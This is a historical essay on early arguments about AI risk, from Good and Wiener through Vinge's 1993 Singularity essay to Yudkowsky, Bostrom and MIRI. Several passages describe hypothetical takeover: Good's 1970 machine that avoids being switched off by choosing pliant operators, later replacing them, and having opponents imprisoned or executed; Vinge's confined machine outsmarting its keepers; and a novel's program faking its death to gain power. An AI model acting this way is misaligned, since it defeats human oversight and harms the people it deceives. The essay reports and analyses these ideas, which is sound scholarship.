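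Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good considers a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to do this for fear of losing its job, and replies that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. A more serious difficulty is that his definition compares the machine with one person at a time. No single person designs a computer, so a machine that beats every individual engineer might still be slower than all of them working together. This would probably delay the explosion rather than prevent it, since the owners could presumably build many copies of the machine.

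The weakest step in Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may not be large or quick. Suppose the first machine scores 100, the first redesign adds 10 points, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Good's argument requires improvements that do not shrink like this, and he gives no reason to expect them. Better designs might also have to wait for experiments and new factories. In 2008 Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, were still debating whether AI could improve itself very quickly.

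An explosion might also be harmless. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) points out that people long ago made tools that could make other tools more precisely than any human hand, which was a "technological singularity" of a kind and nothing to be afraid of. The comparison is a poor guide to what would happen, because people went on designing the lathes and milling machines, while in Good's argument the machines take over the designing too. But it does point to a gap in Good's 1965 paper, where he argues for the explosion but never argues that people would lose control as a result.

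### A machine to save humanity

In the paper, Good urges people to build the machine. It opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good hardly defends this claim beyond saying that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" as well as those it created itself.

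Good mentions control only as a proviso, in the passage that Vinge later quoted, where he says the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This safeguard is odd because people would have to trust the machine before learning from it how to make it trustworthy. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker Barrat notes that people who quote the passage often omit the proviso and the opening sentence. These omissions make Good seem less hopeful and less worried than he was.

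Good tried to put a monetary value on the machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good proposed a million times as much, a "megakeynes", for an ultraintelligent machine, and concluded that a tiny chance of success would justify spending a great deal. He admitted that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant, but he counted only the benefit in his calculation. If the machine might be worth minus a megakeynes, a small chance of success is no longer enough to justify building it.

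He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He called these matters "very real and urgent", and found it curious that people so seldom raised them outside science fiction. For the explosion he cites three of his own works (references 22, 34 and 44): the 1951 review, the 1959 report and a 1962 paper called "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence". According to a line quoted on a Roanoke College course page, he wrote in the 1962 paper that machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and that they would need to do so to make up for the problems caused by their own existence.

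Good already had the idea when he gave the IBM lecture, and he mentioned extermination from the start. Barrat dates the idea almost four years later, to the talks behind the 1965 paper, the first of which Good gave in October 1962. Vinge, who thought Good had stopped short of the worst consequences, did not cite the 1959 report.

### Why not switch it off?

By 1970 Good was paying much more attention to control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and this time he addressed the suggestion that people could simply cut off its power. In his answer, which Muehlhauser quotes, the machine could recommend who should operate it, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs and advising that they be paid well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed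 as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

Turing had mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep machines subservient, and Wiener had replied in effect that people might not know when to do it. In Good's story, people never get the chance to turn the machine off, because they have followed one sensible-looking recommendation after another. At the beginning the machine needs only a reputation for good advice, not weapons. The story assumes that the machine wants to stay switched on, but Good doesn't explain where that wish would come from. He concludes that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

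He also considers a world in which machines have taken over and humans have died out. If the machines were not conscious, their society would be complex but pointless, a "zombie world" with nobody to take an interest in it. Good gives this world a value of zero. He thinks many past human societies were worse, with a negative value, because most people in them lived in misery. So he does not treat human extinction as the worst possible outcome.

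He argued that even if the chance of getting the machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed founding an association for the purpose. In the same paper, he also mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries.

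### From survival to extinction

Good was still willing to rely on the machine's help. In 1982 he wrote, in another passage Muehlhauser quotes, that one could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of ethics.

Years later, Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The evidence is a short autobiography that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, the year he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. The passage is reproduced on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. In it, Good recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks international competition makes people unable to prevent the machines from taking over,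 and writes of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

This was a small reversal. Good had known since 1958 that the machines might exterminate humanity, but he had now lost his confidence that people would manage to avoid it. His new reason, competition between countries, had already appeared in 1966, when a writer named Cade argued that any nation that refused to hand its decisions to a superhuman machine would be dominated by one that did. Good wrote the statement five years after Vinge's essay, so it is not evidence that he made the full argument before Vinge.

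### How much of the argument each man made

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* gives that title to Wiener, but Wiener credited Butler with the early predictions. Wiener makes the second of the four claims, loss of control, better than anyone before him. He also makes the fourth, because he thought that simpler automatic systems were probably already part of the machinery of nuclear war. It is less clear that he makes the first and third. He says that machines can surpass their designers at particular tasks, but he expects the brain to keep its lead at some level for a long time. He takes Butler's "catastrophe" seriously, and a nation might not survive the war machine he describes, but he never says that machines could end humanity or permanently subjugate it. His lasting contribution was to show that people can lose control of a machine that is not superhuman,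 so the danger he describes could arrive well before an ultraintelligent machine.

Good's papers together contain all four claims. In every paper from 1959 onwards he asserts that machines can surpass human intelligence, and he supports this with an argument about how they would get further ahead. He names extermination in 1959 and extinction in 1970. He expects the machine within decades, calls the matter urgent and proposes an association to study it. He was slowest to argue for loss of control. In 1959 he says only that the outcome will depend on the machines, and in 1965 he confines the problem to a proviso, but in 1970 he explains how people might lose the ability to switch a machine off. The 1970 paper alone contains nearly the whole argument, 23 years before Vinge's essay.

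Good wanted to build the machine as soon as possible, but he also thought people should prepare for it while they built it. This is compatible with making the case for worrying about the machine, because the four claims require only that the danger be worth acting on now.

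## What Vinge added, and whom the essay reached

Good had written down nearly the whole argument by 1970, so Vinge had little to add. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, which covers 1863 to 1993, has one entry for Vinge's essay. It describes his claim that physically confining a superhuman machine would probably fail because the machine would outsmart its keepers. Another entry describes Good's warning that people could not simply switch such a machine off, and Muehlhauser gives the same reason there.

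### How much was new in 1993

Both machines get their way by giving advice, but Good's already has a public role and people who trust its judgment, while Vinge's starts with only a narrow data link. So Vinge showed that cutting a machine off from the world doesn't solve Good's problem as long as anyone still listens to it. This was a real but fairly small addition, and fiction had come close to it. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that has spread through computer networks fakes its own death to build up power in secret.

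Good had already predicted a near date in 1965, when he wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 1993 the century was nearly over and no such machine existed, which might have made a careful reader more suspicious of Vinge's forecast.

Vinge's argument from competition had several forerunners. Cade, who had applied it to rival nations in 1966, added that a nation could not control its machine by limiting the data it received, because the machine would then make worse decisions. Cade's point is very close to Vinge's case against built-in rules. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, one of which takes control of the planet. In 1988 Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that people have very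 little choice about building them, since a culture that fails to grow will sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it cannot survive. Vinge extended the argument from nations to businesses and even artists.

Vinge had already used the name "Singularity" ten years earlier, in his January 1983 column for *Omni*, where he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a fiction writer that if superhuman intelligence was coming, he could not write a realistic story about an interstellar future, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The idea behind the name also had a precedent in a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz on what he called the ignorance explosion, in which he doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict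 the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

Vinge had also used these ideas in fiction for decades. Max More notes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) explores linking a brain directly to computerised data. In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people find that the rest of humanity has disappeared.

Almost every part of the essay had appeared somewhere before 1993, but the parts were scattered across an IBM research report, conference papers and novels. Vinge put them into one short text that anyone could get. He allowed people to copy or translate the whole essay in any medium, and NASA's technical reports server also carried it. His web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, mentions translations into Belorussian and Punjabi.

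### The case for influence

An essay can contain nothing new and still start a movement. To show that this one did, someone would have to establish four things:

1. Today's movement grew out of the Extropians (an online group of technological optimists in the 1990s), the Singularity Institute (a nonprofit founded in 2000) and the circle of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
2. These people took the idea of the Singularity from Vinge.
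3. They took it from the 1993 essay, and not from his fiction or his 1983 column.
4. They took the worry from it, and not only the excitement.

Each of these is plausible on its own. The case fails if any of them is false.

### Where the movement came from

There is good evidence that much of the movement descends from these groups. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) lists Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the prominent Extropians. Tabarrok went through the group's archived forum and was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk its members had covered in 1996.

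The Extropians' mailing list opened in 1991, two years before Vinge's essay, so the essay cannot have brought them together. It may have changed what they talked about, but this is hard to check because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that he could publish only posts from 1998 onwards.

Yudkowsky went on to found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ideas from this small circle reached GiveWell, a charity evaluator that later gave rise to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Yudkowsky's writings had led to the creation of the blog Less Wrong. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a staff member wrote that everything he knew about the issue came from Less Wrong, another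 blog called Overcoming Bias, and talking to the Singularity Institute's president.

But other people may have come to the worry without Vinge's influence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell draws on Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine. Russell knew of Vinge, since the 2010 edition of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig quotes Vinge's thirty-year forecast. Still, his central argument is about machines that faithfully pursue the wrong objective, a problem that Wiener wrote about and Vinge hardly mentions.

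Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's concern is harder to trace to Vinge's essay. They had spent decades developing neural networks and did not need Vinge to know that the machines were improving. Both said in 2023 that recent progress had alarmed them. In a 2024 account of its strategy, MIRI describes their public statements as seemingly pivotal in getting people, including machine-learning researchers, to take extinction seriously. But a person alarmed by ChatGPT can still explain the fear with arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been spreading for twenty years. The groups around Bostrom and Yudkowsky are therefore a main source of the movement, though not the only one.

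### What the early readers read

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library. On page 47 he read that history would reach a kind of singularity, where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

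This is a very clear statement of influence, but it concerns an earlier book, not the 1993 essay. The book was *True Names and Other Dangers*, a story collection that SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates to 1987. The sentence on page 47 reworks one from the 1983 *Omni* column, and neither version mentions extinction. Vinge kept the beginning and end nearly the same and changed only the middle, which had referred to the black hole.

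Yudkowsky probably read the 1993 essay soon afterwards, since it was freely available and he was very interested, but he had already decided what to do with his life. *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (Yudkowsky, 1998) makes "educated guesses" about life after "Vernor Vinge's Singularity".

More, a founder of the Extropians, also knew Vinge's fiction first. He read *True Names* in 1987 and *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989. He calls Vinge the first person to explain the Singularity publicly and popularise it, and he reprinted the essay in an anthology he co-edited (Vinge 2013, *Technological Singularity*). He does not say when he first read it or that it changed his mind about anything. Noah Smith, who praised the essays highly, wrote on Noahpinion that the fiction was "what really made Vinge the father of the Singularity".

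Some of the fiction's influence had nothing to do with superhuman machines. Kelly (2010) reports in *Singular Visionary* that many internet veterans cite *True Names* as a seminal influence on their ideas about internet policy, such as whether people should be able to stay anonymous online. Vinge's general fame among programmers is therefore weak evidence that he made them worry about AI.

The best evidence of the essay's own reach comes from Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) cites it as one of seven references for superintelligence, his term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Three of the other six are by Moravec, and one is an online discussion of Vinge's concept, edited by Hanson. None of the paper's 104 references is by Butler, Turing, Wiener or Good. Bostrom had evidently found Vinge before Vinge's predecessors, or at least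 thought him more worth citing.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) may contain an earlier trace of Vinge's essay. It relies on Moravec for its estimates of computing power and does not discuss Vinge, but it refers to "what has been called 'weak superintelligence'". Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for the same idea, a mind that is only faster than a human one. Bostrom could have picked up the term from the essay or from someone who had read it. He thanks Hanson and Hal Finney, both Extropians, for their comments.

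### Excitement first, worry later

Yudkowsky's first response to Vinge was to want the Singularity sooner. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity", which offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

By September 1998, Yudkowsky was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their taking people apart for spare atoms. He thought they might do so for efficiency, even if humans posed no threat to them. He still concluded that people should press on. In the same message in which he described page 47, he wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would stay about the same whether the relevant probabilities were 0% or 90%. All earlier generations had died, he reasoned, and it might not be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something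 greater.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) published a plan in *SITE* for reaching the Singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. The plan proposed a Singularity Institute and included a section on "dealing with opposition". The Institute, now MIRI, opened that July. MIRI now says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to the 2024 account, its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

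That account is a little too simple, because the Institute was thinking about safety almost from the start, but as a feature of the machine it hoped to build soon. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on the organisation's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that is benevolent towards people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the goals and mental architecture that such a machine would need.

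Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done if anyone had built them. He had noticed the problem of friendliness by 2001 but had not slowed down, because he did not believe, emotionally, that he could fail. Now he decided that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write the code. MIRI dates its shift to research on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right values, to around 2003. The article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of a Wikipedia page, puts the change in 2005. These dates may not conflict, because an organisation usually takes longer to change direction than its founder does.

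He attributes the change to an "insight into optimization" and does not mention Vinge. The *Rationality Reading Group*, a guide to his essays, traces his earlier complacency to a belief that intelligence matters more than experience or wisdom. This belief had led him to dismiss the idea that most possible superhuman AIs would produce worthless futures. Vinge's sentence about extinction was available the whole time but does not seem to have made him more cautious.

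Yudkowsky would probably never have tried to design an AI's goals, and so would never have discovered how hard it is, if he had not read page 47. That makes Vinge the source of his interest in superhuman machines, but Yudkowsky came to worry about them on his own.

Vinge was not trying very hard to spread alarm, either. In 1997 the artist Natasha Vita-More, who is married to More, asked him whether people should push the Singularity forward or try to prevent it. In his answer, which More reprints, Vinge again dismissed bans, calling them "essentially futile". He also doubted that a crash government programme would bring the Singularity about sooner. A reader who agreed with him would have had little reason to found an organisation to prevent the Singularity or to speed it up.

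Bostrom was worried as early as 1998, when he wrote that people might come to see superintelligence as a threat to the survival of the human species. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that superintelligence would be harmless, and he thought development might continue even if they could not. These points are close to Vinge's, but Bostrom credits no one for them. When he described the danger in 2002, he referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI and cited Vinge only for the general idea of superintelligence. Citations are an imperfect guide to where a person first met an idea, but nothing in either paper suggests that Bostrom's worry came from Vinge.

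### Other candidates for a founding text

Several later texts have a claim to be the source of the movement. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. His article is a much stronger warning than Vinge's essay, and Bostrom credits the controversy over it with drawing attention to some of the risks that Bostrom himself discusses. But Joy mainly wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, while the organisations that followed mostly tried to work out how to build the technology safely.

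*Creating Friendly AI* is closer to what those organisations did. Good had wanted machines that aimed to serve people, and Yudkowsky tried to specify how to give them that aim. Few people outside his circle read it, though. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* reports that he now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, which would make it a strange text to build a movement on.

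Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the movement its vocabulary, including its definition of an existential risk. He also gave a short, clear example of how superintelligence might go wrong, a version of Wiener's bottle factory with a much more capable machine. Someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

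AI was only one of Bostrom's concerns. In his rough ranking of the most likely causes of sudden extinction, badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might be living in. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. Unlike Vinge, who had never asked for money to study the danger, he argued that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the amount of research on the subject.

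Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more people. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes it as a dense meditation on AI that became a *New York Times* best-seller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. People who entered the field after 2014 are more likely to have got the worry from this book, or from someone who had read it, than from Vinge's 1993 symposium paper.

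Recent histories tend to date the field from around 2000, even when they begin the story much earlier. MIRI begins its account with its own founding and says it was among the first to recognise that superintelligence could be catastrophic. That claim is generous, since Good had proposed an association to study the matter in 1970. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* treats nearly everything before 2000 as speculation and dates more rigorous work to the following decade, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to use decision theory to analyse AI systems.

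The same chapter quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* (2003) placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". It calls his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because their grand claims had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. That is a fair reason to date an academic discipline from the 2000s, but not the worry itself, since Bostrom also had no observations of superintelligent machines in 2002.
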